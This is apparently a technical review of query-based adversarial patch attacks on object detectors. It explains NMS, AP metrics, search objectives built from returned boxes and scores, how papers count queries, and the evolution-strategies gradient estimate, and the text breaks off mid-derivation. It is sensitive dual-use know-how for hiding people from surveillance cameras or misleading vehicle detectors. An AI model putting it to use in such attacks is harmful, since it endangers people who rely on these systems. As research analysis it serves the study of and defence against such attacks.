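# Query-based adversarial patch attacks on object detectors using returned boxes and scores

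## What does a detector return, and what is a query?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of detections, one for each object it finds. Each detection has a box, a class label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Surveillance systems and self-driving cars rely on these detections. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, printed or pasted into the image, that causes the detector to miss an object or give it the wrong label.

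The first patch attacks on detectors used a local copy of the network to compute how each pixel of the patch affected the output. In a query-based attack, the attacker instead sends an image to the detector, reads the returned boxes and scores, changes the patch and sends another image. The attack's success depends a good deal on what the detector discards before it returns anything.

### From raw boxes to a short list

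Take a photograph of a street with a pedestrian, a parked car and a stop sign. The network does not produce three boxes for it. It produces hundreds or thousands, most of them on nothing in particular and several on each real object, because neighbouring positions in the network respond to the same pedestrian. Suppose that these seven are the ones with scores worth looking at:

| Raw box | Label | Score | Overlap with a higher-scoring box | What happens to it |
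|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | person | 0.91 | none | goes on the list |
| B | car | 0.88 | none | goes on the list |
| C | person | 0.84 | 0.78 with A | drops out in favour of A |
| D | person | 0.62 | 0.55 with A | drops out in favour of A |
| E | car | 0.47 | 0.70 with B | drops out in favour of B |
| F | stop sign | 0.35 | none | goes on the list |
| G | person (really a lamp post) | 0.12 | none | falls below the score threshold |

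*A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) sets out the usual two-step clean-up as an algorithm. First, the score threshold, 0.25 in this example, removes box G. Then non-maximum suppression (NMS) sorts the remaining boxes by score, moves the top one to the output list, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount (here 0.5), and repeats with the highest-scoring box left. Box A eliminates C and D, box B eliminates E, and F stays because it doesn't overlap any other box by more than 0.5. The user receives A, B and F, but not the other four boxes. If a patch pushes A below the threshold, the detector may return C in its place, as a replacement box.

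Detectors differ in how they produce their raw boxes. YOLO, the family that industry uses most for real-time work, is a one-stage design, meaning that a single pass through the network produces all the boxes and class probabilities. The original version, from *You Only Look Once* (2015), produced 98 boxes per image, two for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid. For an image 416 pixels wide, YOLOv2 predicted five boxes per cell on a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 in total. Each YOLOv2 box has an objectness value (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a probability for each class given that there is an object. The score returned to the user is usually the product of the objectness value and the class probability.

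*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) detects objects in two stages. In the first, a region proposal network tries nine box shapes at every position and scores each only for whether it contains an object, which gives roughly 20,000 boxes for a 1000 by 600 pixel image. An internal round of NMS leaves about 2,000 region proposals. At test time, up to 300 of these go to the second stage, which assigns classes and adjusts the boxes. The user sees none of these intermediate results, but an attacker with full access does. *DOEPatch* (2023), a gradient-based method, takes person-related boxes directly from the proposal network and includes their scores in its loss. Someone who has only the final list cannot tell whether a pedestrian is missing because no proposal covered them or because the second stage classified them as background.

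Some newer detectors need no NMS. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, report that most YOLO detectors still depend on it, but that YOLOv10 and YOLO26 learn to output one box per object directly, as do the transformer detectors that descend from DETR. These detectors return the same kind of list, but there should be fewer overlapping boxes left out of it.

### Measuring overlap and accuracy

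The overlap in the table is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes around the pedestrian are each 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 80 × 200 = 16,000 square pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the shift is 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33. Most evaluations treat a detection as correct when its IoU with the true box reaches 0.5, so a detection shifted 20 pixels from the true box would still count as correct, but one shifted 50 pixels would not.

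Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's accuracy on one class over a whole test set. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector returns five "person" detections. In descending order of score, they are right (0.95), right (0.90), wrong (0.70), right (0.60) and wrong (0.40), and the detector misses the fourth pedestrian. At each point in this list, precision is the share of detections so far that are right, and recall is the share of the four pedestrians found so far. Precision is 1 when the first pedestrian is found, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. Each pedestrian accounts for a quarter of the recall, and the missed one contributes 0, so the area is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0), or about 0.69. The mean of the AP over all classes is the mAP.

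If a patch hides the second pedestrian, the AP drops to 0.42. If the patch instead hides nobody but causes one false "person" detection with a score of 0.97, the AP drops to 0.48 under the usual convention, which takes at each recall level the best precision at that level or any higher one. A lower AP therefore doesn't prove that anyone disappeared. The attack in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) exploits this by targeting correct and false detections at once, which does more damage than targeting either alone.

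AP figures from different papers are also hard to compare because benchmarks and score thresholds differ. The older benchmark, Pascal VOC, samples the precision-recall curve at 11 levels of recall. The current standard, COCO, uses 101 levels and also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which lowers the number. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) measured the same YOLOv3 detector at score thresholds of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5 and got an mAP of 55.4, 50.3 and 40.9 percent. With their patch in the image, the figures were 13.8, 10.4 and 7.2 percent. Comparing the patched figure at 0.5 with the unpatched figure at 0.001 would make the drop look more than six points larger than it is when both are measured at 0.001.

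Many papers instead report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of targets or images on which the attack meets the paper's own criterion, and these criteria are not interchangeable. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which attacks aircraft detection in aerial images, counts a target as hidden when no box of its class overlaps the true box enough. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) takes the class with the highest score in the clean image and requires that its best score anywhere in the patched image fall by at least 0.25 and end at 0.10 or less. If a patch shifts a pedestrian's box far enough to the side without lowering its score, the attack succeeds by the first rule and fails by the second. The same happens when a patch hides one of two pedestrians, if the first rule is applied only to the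 hidden one.

### What a patch does

A patch replaces pixels outright. If M is a mask with the value 1 where the patch P sits and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot P,$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The better-known kind of adversarial example adds a faint disturbance to the picture instead, small enough to escape notice. That kind assumes control over the image file. A patch can hang on a wall or on a jacket, which is why people who worry about real cameras study it.

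Most patches aim to hide an object, but others aim to change its label. In an example from MohajerAnsari and colleagues, a square of 60 pixels changes the detector's output from a boat with a score of 0.91 to a cat with a score of 0.92. Trying to hide an object can also change its label. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, wanted only to hide people, but when they lowered the "person" probability, the detector tended to switch to another class. One of their patches came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector returned "teddy bear" instead of "person". They placed their patch in the middle of the body, but a patch need not touch its target. Lee and Kolter suppressed detections across the whole scene with a patch that covers none of the objects.

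The number of images a patch has to work on also matters. A per-image patch is made for a single image, so the attacker must repeat the search for each new one. A universal patch has to work on many images, including ones not used in the search. MohajerAnsari and colleagues make per-image patches. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, make universal patches that hide people. Universal patches are harder to make, but anyone who wants to carry a printed patch around needs something similar, because the camera never records the same image twice.

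The standard remedy for changing views is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the attack's result over random changes in how the patch appears. Lee and Kolter write the universal version as

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\; t\sim T}\big[J(h(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y)\big].$$

Here δ is the patch, x an image from the collection D with true objects y, and t a random transformation. A pastes the transformed patch into the image, h is the detector, and J measures how wrong the output is. In their experiments, t tilted the patch by up to 5 degrees, rotated it in the image plane by up to 10 degrees, resized it to between 80 and 120 pixels, shifted its position, and multiplied its brightness by 0.4 to 1.6. A patch that does well on average over these transformations should work better when captured by a real camera. However, MohajerAnsari and colleagues point out that progress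 under EOT may not match progress in the untransformed view, and they report the two separately.

### How much the attacker can see

With gradients ("white-box" access), one backward pass through the network gives the direction of improvement for every pixel of the patch. With boxes and scores, the attacker can tell when one patch is slightly better than another, but has to find better patches by trial and error. With labels alone, which for a detector means boxes and class names without scores, the attacker can't see a small improvement until a detection changes class or disappears. Lapid and colleagues concede that their method needs the scores, but argue that many commercial interfaces supply them.

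The term "black-box" can refer to any of these. It also covers transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes gradients on a substitute network and hopes that the patch will also work on the real target. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) classifies transfer attacks as "grey-box", while Lapid and colleagues use that term for partial knowledge of the system.

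Even the middle level of access gives an attacker less information about a detector than about a classifier. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) places the usual detector interface somewhere between score-based and label-only access. In the setting that score-based attacks usually assume, an image classifier with 80 classes returns 80 scores for every image, so the attacker can see the correct class's score fall while a wrong one rises. A detector returns only the boxes that survive NMS, each with the score of its top class. In the street example, the attacker can see that box A has gone from 0.91 to 0.86, which a bare label would not show, but cannot see box C, which NMS suppresses at 0.84, or the second most likely class for A. Boxes below the score threshold are not returned either, so the attacker cannot tell a score of 0.24 from one of 0.02.

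Liang and colleagues do not fully keep to this limit in their own objective, which subtracts the highest score among the wrong classes. An interface of the kind they describe would not return that score while the label is still correct. Their attack is also not a patch attack in the sense used here, because it changes rectangles of the image within a small bound (0.05) and leaves no opaque pattern. It is useful here for its description of the interface.

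The first patch attacks on detectors used gradients. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, found that a patch designed for image classifiers did not affect Faster R-CNN, so they trained their own by back-propagation. It cut the detector's mAP from 75.1 percent to below 1, and their abstract calls the attack "black-box" because the patch transfers between detectors. Lee and Kolter later noticed that the patch's colour values fell outside the valid range for an image. With the colours clipped, the DPATCH method lowered the mAP of their YOLOv3 only from 55.4 to 39.6 percent. In 2019, Thys and colleagues made a card about 40 centimetres square that hides the person holding it. In their digital tests it reduced the recall of YOLOv2 from 100 percent to 26, while a patch of random noise reduced it to 87. The initial recall was 100 percent by construction, because they used the detector's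 own output on the clean images as the ground truth. They got this best result by minimising objectness alone, a value that a list of final scores does not show separately. Attacks that do not need the detector's internals appeared around 2020. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *An adversarial attack on DNN-based black-box object detectors*, presented one for both one-stage and two-stage models in March of that year, and *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) searched for mosaic-like car textures without using the model's weights. Liang and colleagues describe theirs as the first query-based attack on object detection, which seems inconsistent with these two papers. Work on gradient-based attacks continues, and *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) still assumes full access to the detector when making its patches.

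### Candidates and image calls

Papers report the number of "queries" an attack uses, but the word can refer to either image calls or candidates. An image call is one image sent through the detector, and a candidate is one version of the patch that the search tries. The two counts are usually the same for a per-image patch without EOT. A universal patch takes more image calls than candidates because the attacker has to paste each candidate into many images to measure how well it works, and into several transformed views of each image if the attack uses EOT. With 40 images and five views of each, one candidate takes 200 image calls.

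Liang and colleagues count image calls and cap them at about 4,000 per picture. Lapid and colleagues give a budget of 110,000 queries, based on 110 candidates in each of 1,000 rounds. This budget counts candidates rather than image calls, and their algorithm scores each candidate by its average loss over a set of images. With ten images per candidate, the same run would need 1.1 million image calls.

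The search procedure can make further calls within a single update. In the method of Guo and colleagues, when a new candidate does not beat the old one overall, the algorithm goes through the targets one at a time. If the new candidate did at least as well on a target, the algorithm copies that target's patches into the old candidate and tests the hybrid. A single update on an image with eight aircraft can thus take up to nine calls, so multiplying population size by number of rounds would undercount them.

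MohajerAnsari and colleagues report the same runs in both units. For two versions of their attack on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, one table gives median query counts of 1,079, 133, 177 and 111, and another gives 49, 6, 8 and 5. Each larger number is exactly 22 times the smaller one plus one, so the smaller numbers almost certainly count rounds of the search, with 22 image calls per round and one more for the clean picture. For YOLOS, a transformer detector, both tables give 290, and the unit is unclear. The paper compares its 49 with the 110,000 of Lapid and colleagues and reports a reduction of more than three orders of magnitude, but with 1,079 the ratio is about 100. Even that ratio compares different quantities, because the 110,000 counts candidates for a patch that should work on any picture, while the 1,079 counts image calls for a patch that has to work on only one.

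## How do boxes and scores become a search objective?

Each query to the detector returns a list of detections, but a search needs a single number, the objective, to compare candidate patches. Some papers minimise this number and others maximise its negative, which is equivalent. The formula matters because two sensible objectives can rank the same patches differently, and because the detector discards much of what the attacker would like to measure.

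### The highest score and the sum of scores

MohajerAnsari and colleagues use the highest score that the detector still gives to the class under attack. Let t be the class with the highest score in the clean image, and let detection j in the patched image x′ have label c_j and score s_j. The objective is

$$F_{\max}(x') = \max_{j:\,c_j=t} s_j ,$$

or 0 if the detector returns nothing of class t. Their search maximises the drop from the clean score. If a boat with a clean score of 0.91 falls to 0.40, the drop is 0.51. If the detector returns a cat and no boat, the drop is the full 0.91. They can also add the same score averaged over EOT views, and a penalty for patches that are conspicuous or hard to print.

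An attack can minimize the highest score returned for the target class anywhere in the image. This works well when the image contains one object of that class. With two boats at 0.91 and 0.85, the objective does not change when a patch lowers only the second boat's score, and it stops falling once the first boat's score drops below 0.85. If a patch hides both boats but causes a false "boat" detection at 0.90, the objective falls by only 0.01.

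Lapid and colleagues, who search a generative model for their patches, add up all the "person" detections instead:

$$L_{\text{det}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j} O_{ij}\,P_{ij}.$$

O_ij is the objectness of detection j in image i, and P_ij is its probability of being a person. The paper defines n as the population size, but its algorithm computes a separate loss for each candidate by averaging over images, so n makes more sense as the number of images. The full objective also includes a term that penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, with a weight of 0.1, and a term that uses a separate image classifier to keep the patch looking like a particular kind of object. Neither term requires an image call, since both depend only on the patch.

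The formula multiplies two internal values for each detection, and their product is usually the returned score, so the inner sum is the sum of the returned "person" scores.

Lapid and colleagues also tried minimising objectness alone, which worked less well. They suggest that the product better reflects the detector's overall confidence that a person is there. Thys and colleagues had got their best patch from objectness alone, but the two attacks differ in their use of gradients, their detectors and their kinds of patch, so neither result refutes the other.

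### Counting each target separately

Neither the maximum nor the sum records which object a score belongs to. Guo and colleagues, who attack several aircraft in the same image, compute one value per target and then add the values up:

$$f_t = \max_j S_t(d_j), \qquad S_t(d_j)=\begin{cases} s_j & \text{if } c_j=c_t \text{ and } \mathrm{IoU}(b_j,g_t)\ge\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad F=\sum_t f_t .$$

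Here d_j is a detection with box b_j, and target t has true label c_t and true box g_t. A detection counts toward a target only if it has the right label and overlaps the true box by at least τ, which is set to 0.3. The score threshold is also 0.3.

A constructed example shows how much the choice of objective can matter. An image contains two objects of the same class, A with a clean score of 0.90 and B with 0.60, and the score threshold is 0.3. Patch 1 only lowers A's score to 0.55. Patch 2 only removes B from the list. Patch 3 replaces A's box with another of the same class, which has a score of 0.50 and an IoU of only 0.25 with A's true box.

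| | Clean image | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at or near A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.50 (IoU 0.25) |
| Detection at B | 0.60 | 0.60 | none | 0.60 |
| Plain sum of scores | 1.50 | 1.15 | **0.90** | 1.10 |
| Highest score | 0.90 | **0.60** | 0.90 | **0.60** |
| Sum per target with the IoU condition | 1.50 | 1.15 | 0.90 | **0.60** |

A search that minimises the plain sum of the scores would keep patch 2. A search that minimises the highest score would rank patches 1 and 3 equally and patch 2 no better than no patch, although patch 2 is the only one that removes an object from the list without leaving anything in its place. With the IoU condition, patch 3 ranks first because its shifted box no longer counts as a detection of A.

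Which of these is right depends on the attacker's goal. Patch 3 works well for lowering measured AP, since the shifted box counts as an error, but that box would still alert a guard who only wants to know whether somebody is in the yard. The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in IoU. If the shifted box had an IoU of 0.31 instead of 0.25, its score of 0.50 would count in full, the total for patch 3 would be 1.10, and patch 2 would win. Moving a box doesn't reduce the total until its IoU falls below 0.3, at which point its entire score is removed.

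The IoU condition also needs true boxes. An attacker can get these by querying the detector once with the clean image, and *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a paper on transfer attacks, notes that attacks on detectors commonly treat the clean detections as ground truth. Guo and colleagues seem to have used human annotations, because 4.67 percent of their aircraft count as hidden from YOLOv3u before they apply any patch. These aircraft, about 19 of 407, start with an objective of 0, so the search cannot improve the objective for them.

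Even a sum of per-target values can mislead when each target has its own patches. Suppose a new candidate lowers one aircraft's value from 0.90 to 0.50 but raises another's from 0.40 to 0.85. The total rises from 1.30 to 1.35, so a search that compares only totals would reject the candidate and lose the large improvement on the first aircraft. The hybrid candidates that Guo and colleagues test are meant to keep such improvements. Their attack does better than Bbox-Att, an earlier method that uses a single overall value, but the two methods also use different patches, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate values contribute.

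### What the returned list leaves out

All of these formulas assume that a returned score tracks the patch's effect on the object. NMS can make this assumption false. The pedestrian in the earlier street example had three raw boxes, with scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.62, and the detector returned only the first. If a patch lowers that box's score to 0.70 and leaves the others unchanged, the detector returns the 0.84 box instead. The attacker sees a drop of 0.07, although the original box's score fell by 0.21. Lowering that score further, even to 0.01, doesn't change the output. To hide the pedestrian, the patch has to bring all three scores below the threshold, but the attacker can see only the highest one at each step.

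A sum of scores can even rise as the attack makes progress. The detector did not return the 0.62 box before because it overlapped the original box by more than 0.5. If it doesn't overlap the 0.84 box by that much, the detector now returns both, and the sum goes from 0.91 to 1.46. The highest score per target avoids this problem, since it would fall from 0.91 to 0.84.

(The box left by patch 3 in the two-object example is not a replacement box in this sense. With an IoU of only 0.25 it would have survived NMS in the clean image if its score had been high enough, so the patch must have moved it or raised its score.)

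Liang and colleagues name replacement boxes and the number of possible boxes as the two main difficulties in attacking a detector without gradients. Two corners define a box, so an image of d pixels has on the order of d² possible boxes.

The score threshold also hides differences between low scores. With a threshold of 0.3, every lower score reads as 0, so the objective is flat below that point and can't be used to rank two patches that both hide the object, even if one lowers the true score further. This matters for a printed patch, because a pedestrian scored at 0.29 may reappear when the light changes, while one at 0.01 probably won't. The threshold also loosens some success criteria. MohajerAnsari and colleagues require the class's highest score to end at 0.10 or less, but with a threshold of 0.3, a true score of 0.29 would read as 0 and pass.

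At the threshold, the objective instead changes too much. Lowering B's score from 0.31 to 0.29 removes B from the returned boxes and takes 0.31 off the sum of scores, while lowering A's from 0.90 to 0.60 takes off only 0.30. A search that minimises the sum will therefore tend to eliminate weak detections before it lowers the scores of strong ones by much.

A flat objective is a bigger problem for attacks that try to create a detection or change a label. The attacker cannot see the score of a false "person" rise from 0.02 to 0.28, because the detector returns the box only once the score crosses 0.3. Similarly, the attacker cannot see the score of "cat" for a box labelled "boat" until it exceeds the score of "boat". Averaging over many images helps a little, because the result for each image changes abruptly but the average changes in smaller steps. If one universal patch hides the pedestrian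 in 22 of 40 images and another in 20, their averages will usually differ.

### Moving boxes and adding false ones

Liang and colleagues designed the objective of their Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA) around the two ways in which they count a detection as defeated: its box overlaps the true one by less than 0.5, or its label is wrong. For N returned detections and M true objects, they minimise

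$$H=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[\mathrm{IoU}(b_n,g_m)\,\mathbb{1}[s_n\ge\zeta]+\lambda\Big(s_n-\max_{C\ne y_m}p_n(C)\Big)\mathbb{1}[s_n<\zeta]\Big].$$

Here 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, y_m is the true label of object m, p_n(C) is the probability that detection n belongs to class C, and λ balances the two parts. While a detection scores at least ζ = 0.90, the search tries to move its box off the object, presumably because a very confident label is hard to change directly. Below 0.90, it tries to narrow the margin between the detection's score and that of the best wrong class. To save time, Liang and colleagues compare only boxes and objects of the same class, which with Y classes cuts the number of pairs from about MN to about MN/Y.

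Unlike the IoU condition of Guo and colleagues, the first part of this formula falls a little whenever a box moves a little. However, the switch can push the search in the wrong direction. With λ = 1, a detection with a score of 0.91 and an IoU of 0.80 adds 0.80 to the objective. If a change to the image lowers the score to 0.89 and the best wrong class is at 0.03, the same detection adds 0.86. The change brings the attack closer to success but raises the objective, so a search that accepts only improvements would reject it.

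The formula also penalises most false detections. A false "person" with a score of 0.50 adds its margin once for every real person in the image, wherever the false box is. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, whose first author also led the PRFA paper, takes the opposite approach with GARSDC, a method that tries to reduce correct detections and increase false ones at the same time. The argument is that false detections can keep a new correct detection from replacing the one just removed. This presumably happens through NMS, which can discard better-placed boxes when they overlap a badly placed box with a higher score.

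GARSDC separates true detections from false ones by the usual IoU limit of 0.5. Let m_i be the margin of detection i, meaning the score of its own class minus the highest score of any other class. With the signs worked out, the objective is

$$F = w_1\sum_{i\in \text{true}} m_i \;-\; w_2\sum_{i\in \text{false}} m_i , \qquad w_1=w_2=0.5 .$$

If an image has one true detection with a margin of 0.70 and one false detection with a margin of 0.30, F is 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20. A second false detection with the same margin as the first lowers F to 0.05, even though the detector finds the real object as well as before. When the method alters only one rectangle of the image, it multiplies each margin by the IoU between the detection's box and that rectangle, so detections in one corner don't affect the score of a change in another.

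On the detectors YOLOX and GFL, the combination did better than either half alone and took the fewest queries. A more informative test put the combined objective into PRFA without changing PRFA's search. The mAP after the attack fell from 0.31 to 0.27 on GFL and from 0.31 to 0.28 on YOLOX, compared with clean values of 0.59 and 0.52. The average number of queries changed little, rising from about 3,570 to 3,604 on GFL and falling from 3,220 to 3,109 on YOLOX. For large objects on GFL, the mAP stayed at 0.45.

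The objective helps, but accounts for a small part of GARSDC's advantage on GFL, where the complete method reaches an mAP of 0.16. Much of the rest comes from its starting point, a set of disturbances that the attacker computes with gradients on other detectors. Giving PRFA a similar start lowered its mAP on GFL from 0.31 to 0.21, but made no difference on YOLOX. Averaged over six detectors, GARSDC's mAP is about 0.12 lower than PRFA's, and it needs about 1,000 fewer queries per image (roughly 2,540 instead of 3,550). The abstract describes this as a reduction by "about 1000 times", which is easy to misread as a thousandfold reduction. Both methods spread a faint disturbance over the image, so none of these numbers comes from a patch attack.

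Adding false detections also seems to be easier than removing existing ones. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, ran several attacks on YOLOv11 using images in which the detector found exactly one object. Square Attack, a random search that changes square areas, added a new detection in 79.2 percent of cases, averaging 107 queries. Under the same distortion limit, it removed the existing detection in only 27.7 percent of cases, averaging 274 queries. PRFA added a detection in 55.6 percent of cases and removed one in 17.7 percent. An attack whose objective includes false detections can therefore lower the mAP more easily, but this does little for someone who wants to walk past a camera unseen.

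Changing the label was hardest, with success rates of 5.4 percent for Square Attack and 0.2 percent for PRFA. Results on the transformer detector RT-DETR were similarly poor. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suspect that their loss function gives the search too little guidance toward a new label. That explanation would fit an interface that shows a class only once it is the most likely.

### Adding up progress or taking the worst case

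When a patch has to succeed on several things at once, a sum lets a large gain on one make up for no gain on another. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, faced this problem with a patch that has to hide a pedestrian from an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, each with its own detector. They measure progress on each detector as

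$$\mathrm{dis} = \frac{f(x)-f(x')}{f(x)-\theta},$$

where f(x) is the pedestrian's score in the clean image, f(x′) the score with the patch, and θ the threshold below which the pedestrian counts as undetected. Progress is 0 at the start and 1 when the score reaches the threshold. The search then maximises

$$J = e^{\lambda\,\min(\mathrm{dis}_{\text{visible}},\;\mathrm{dis}_{\text{infrared}})},$$

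so only the detector that is further from defeat counts.

Suppose both clean scores are 0.90 and θ is 0.5. One patch removes the pedestrian from the visible detector's output, which counts as a score of 0, but doesn't affect the infrared detector. Its progress values are 2.25 and 0. A second patch lowers both scores to exactly 0.5, so its progress values are 1 and 1. The sum is higher for the first patch (2.25 against 2), although the second needs only a slight improvement to defeat both detectors. The minimum is higher for the second patch (1 against 0).

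Wei and colleagues tested this on 120 images with YOLOv3 as the detector, counting an attack as a success only if both the visible and infrared detectors missed the pedestrian. The ASR was 73.33 percent (88 images) with the minimum of the two progress values and 50.83 percent (61 images) with their sum. The sum also reduced AP less on both detectors, by 85.37 percent rather than 99.19 on visible images and by 66.99 percent rather than 74.31 on infrared ones. This is the clearest evidence that the form of the objective can matter a great deal, though it comes from one comparison on one detector family.

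The role of the exponential is less clear. In the paper's experiments, the attack improves when λ goes from 1 to 2 and gets much worse at 3. But the selection step only compares two patches to see which has the higher J, and the result is the same for any positive λ. Either some other step of the search uses the size of J, or part of the difference is chance.

Taking the worst case works poorly when progress comes on one target at a time. In the earlier example with objects A and B, it would give all three patches a value of 0, because each leaves one object unaffected. It suits the attack by Wei and colleagues better, because changing the shape of their patch affects both detectors at once.

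### Which objectives fit the interface?

Some of the formulas above need more than the usual interface returns:

| Objective | What it uses | Available from the returned list? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score of the class | labels and scores | yes |
| Sum of objectness times class probability | scores of one class | yes, if the returned score is this product |
| Highest score per target with the IoU condition | boxes, labels, scores, true boxes | yes, with clean detections as the true boxes |
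| Worst-case progress | one score from each detector | yes |
| PRFA's switch | the above, plus the best score among other classes | only the IoU part |
| GARSDC's true and false detections | the above, plus the best score among other classes | no |

Not having the best wrong-class score hurts PRFA most when the detection's confidence is low and the label is close to changing. Liang and colleagues use class probabilities that add up to 1, so a detection at 0.89 leaves at most 0.11 for any other class. The margin between the two scores must then lie between 0.78 and 0.89, and the attacker could simply use the detection's score in its place. At a score of 0.50, the margin could be anything from 0 to 0.50.

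For GARSDC, an attacker could also replace the margins with the returned scores and minimise the total score of true detections minus the total score of false ones. This would keep the main idea, but the published results rely on the full margins, so they do not show how well this version works.

### Boxes and labels without scores

If the detector returns no scores, the score-based objectives reduce to counting the objects it still detects. Wang and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can be enough with their Evaporate Attack, which uses only the positions and labels of the detections and aims to hide every object in the image. It fooled YOLOv3 on 84 percent of images and Faster R-CNN on 48 percent, counting an image only if all its objects had disappeared.

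The GARSDC paper repeats PRFA's claim to be the first query-based attack on object detection. The Evaporate Attack was an earlier query-based attack on detectors, so PRFA could at most be the first of a narrower kind, such as attacks that combine boxes with top scores.

An attacker without scores can get a graded objective in two ways. One is to use the boxes, because their coordinates can shift gradually before a detection disappears. The other is to start with a successful attack and reduce the change it makes to the image. Liang and colleagues describe some label-only attacks on image classifiers that do this, searching for images that still fool the model while moving closer to the original. The objective is the size of the change, which the attacker can measure without the model, and each query only has to show whether the attack still works. For a patch, the natural equivalent would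 be to start with one large enough to hide the object and make it smaller.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues do something similar with faint disturbances. They first look for a small set of pixels that is enough by itself to make the detector return the object, which takes about 2,125 model calls per image. They then add noise of various strengths to those pixels and keep the successful change that distorts the image least. On YOLOv11, with a tight limit on visible distortion, their best version removed the detection in 32.67 percent of images, compared with 9.96 percent for noise around the edge of the box and 0.29 percent for noise over the whole image. The score-based attacks in the same paper used different distortion limits, so we can't compare the results to measure how much an attacker gains from having scores.

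These rates are all for images with a single detection. Navaratnarajah and colleagues also tried 200 images with several detections, and they call the results similar in their main text. In their supplement, however, they describe the task as much harder and report that, even with scores available, the attacks removed the chosen detection in only about 5 percent of cases under one distortion limit and at most 16 percent under another.

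## How can a patch be improved without gradients?

Attackers can compute their chosen objective for any candidate patch, but the result doesn't show them which pixels to change. Practical methods change many pixels at once, because testing each value separately would take too many queries. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026), a paper on training neural networks without gradients, gives the number as two evaluations per variable, one with the value raised and one with it lowered. A colour patch of 256 by 256 pixels, the size that Lapid and colleagues generate, has 196,608 values, so one update would require testing 393,216 candidates. If the attacker tests each candidate on 40 images, one update would take almost 16 million image calls.

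### Estimating a direction from random noise

Natural evolution strategies (NES) test several copies of the patch, each with different random noise added everywhere. They then average the noise samples, with weights that depend on the resulting objective values. This average points roughly in the direction that increases the objective, so the search moves the patch in the opposite direction.

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, derive this from the idea of a search distribution. Let x be the current patch, written as a list of d pixel values. Each candidate is z = x + σε, where ε is a list of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the strength of the noise. Instead of the objective F at x itself, NES minimises its average over all the candidates that the noise could produce:

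$$J(x)=\mathbb{E}[F(z)]=\int F(z)\,\pi(z\mid x)\,dz .$$

Here π is the probability density of the candidates. In this integral only π depends on x, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

$$\nabla J(x)=\int F(z)\,\nabla_x\pi(z\mid x)\,dz=\mathbb{E}\big[F(z)\,\nabla_x\log\pi(z\mid x)\big].$$

For Gaussian noise, log π is −‖z − x‖²/2σ² plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to x is (z − x)/σ², which is just ε/σ. Replacing the expectation with an average over M noise samples gives the estimator:

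$$\nabla J(x)\approx\frac{1}{M\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{M}F(x+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i .$$

The attacker knows every ε because it generated the noise, and it computes F from the returned boxes and scores. The derivation never uses a derivative of F. F can even jump, as it does when a detection drops below the score threshold, because averaging over the noise turns the jump into a slope. This only helps if the noise is strong enough to put some candidates on the other side of the jump. If all candidates get the same value of F, the attacker can't tell from those values how to change the patch.

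The full method of Wierstra and colleagues also adapts the spread of the noise and rescales the gradient to account for it, which is why the method is called "natural". Attacks usually use the simpler form in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where the spread σ is fixed and the same for every variable. The rescaling then multiplies the estimate by σ² without changing its direction. That paper also lists other names for the same estimator, including "simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation" and "zero-order gradient estimation", so two attacks with different names may be nearly the same.

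Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, applied NES to image classifiers. They use each noise sample twice, once added and once subtracted:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2M\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[F(x+\sigma\varepsilon_i)-F(x-\sigma\varepsilon_i)\big]\,\varepsilon_i .$$

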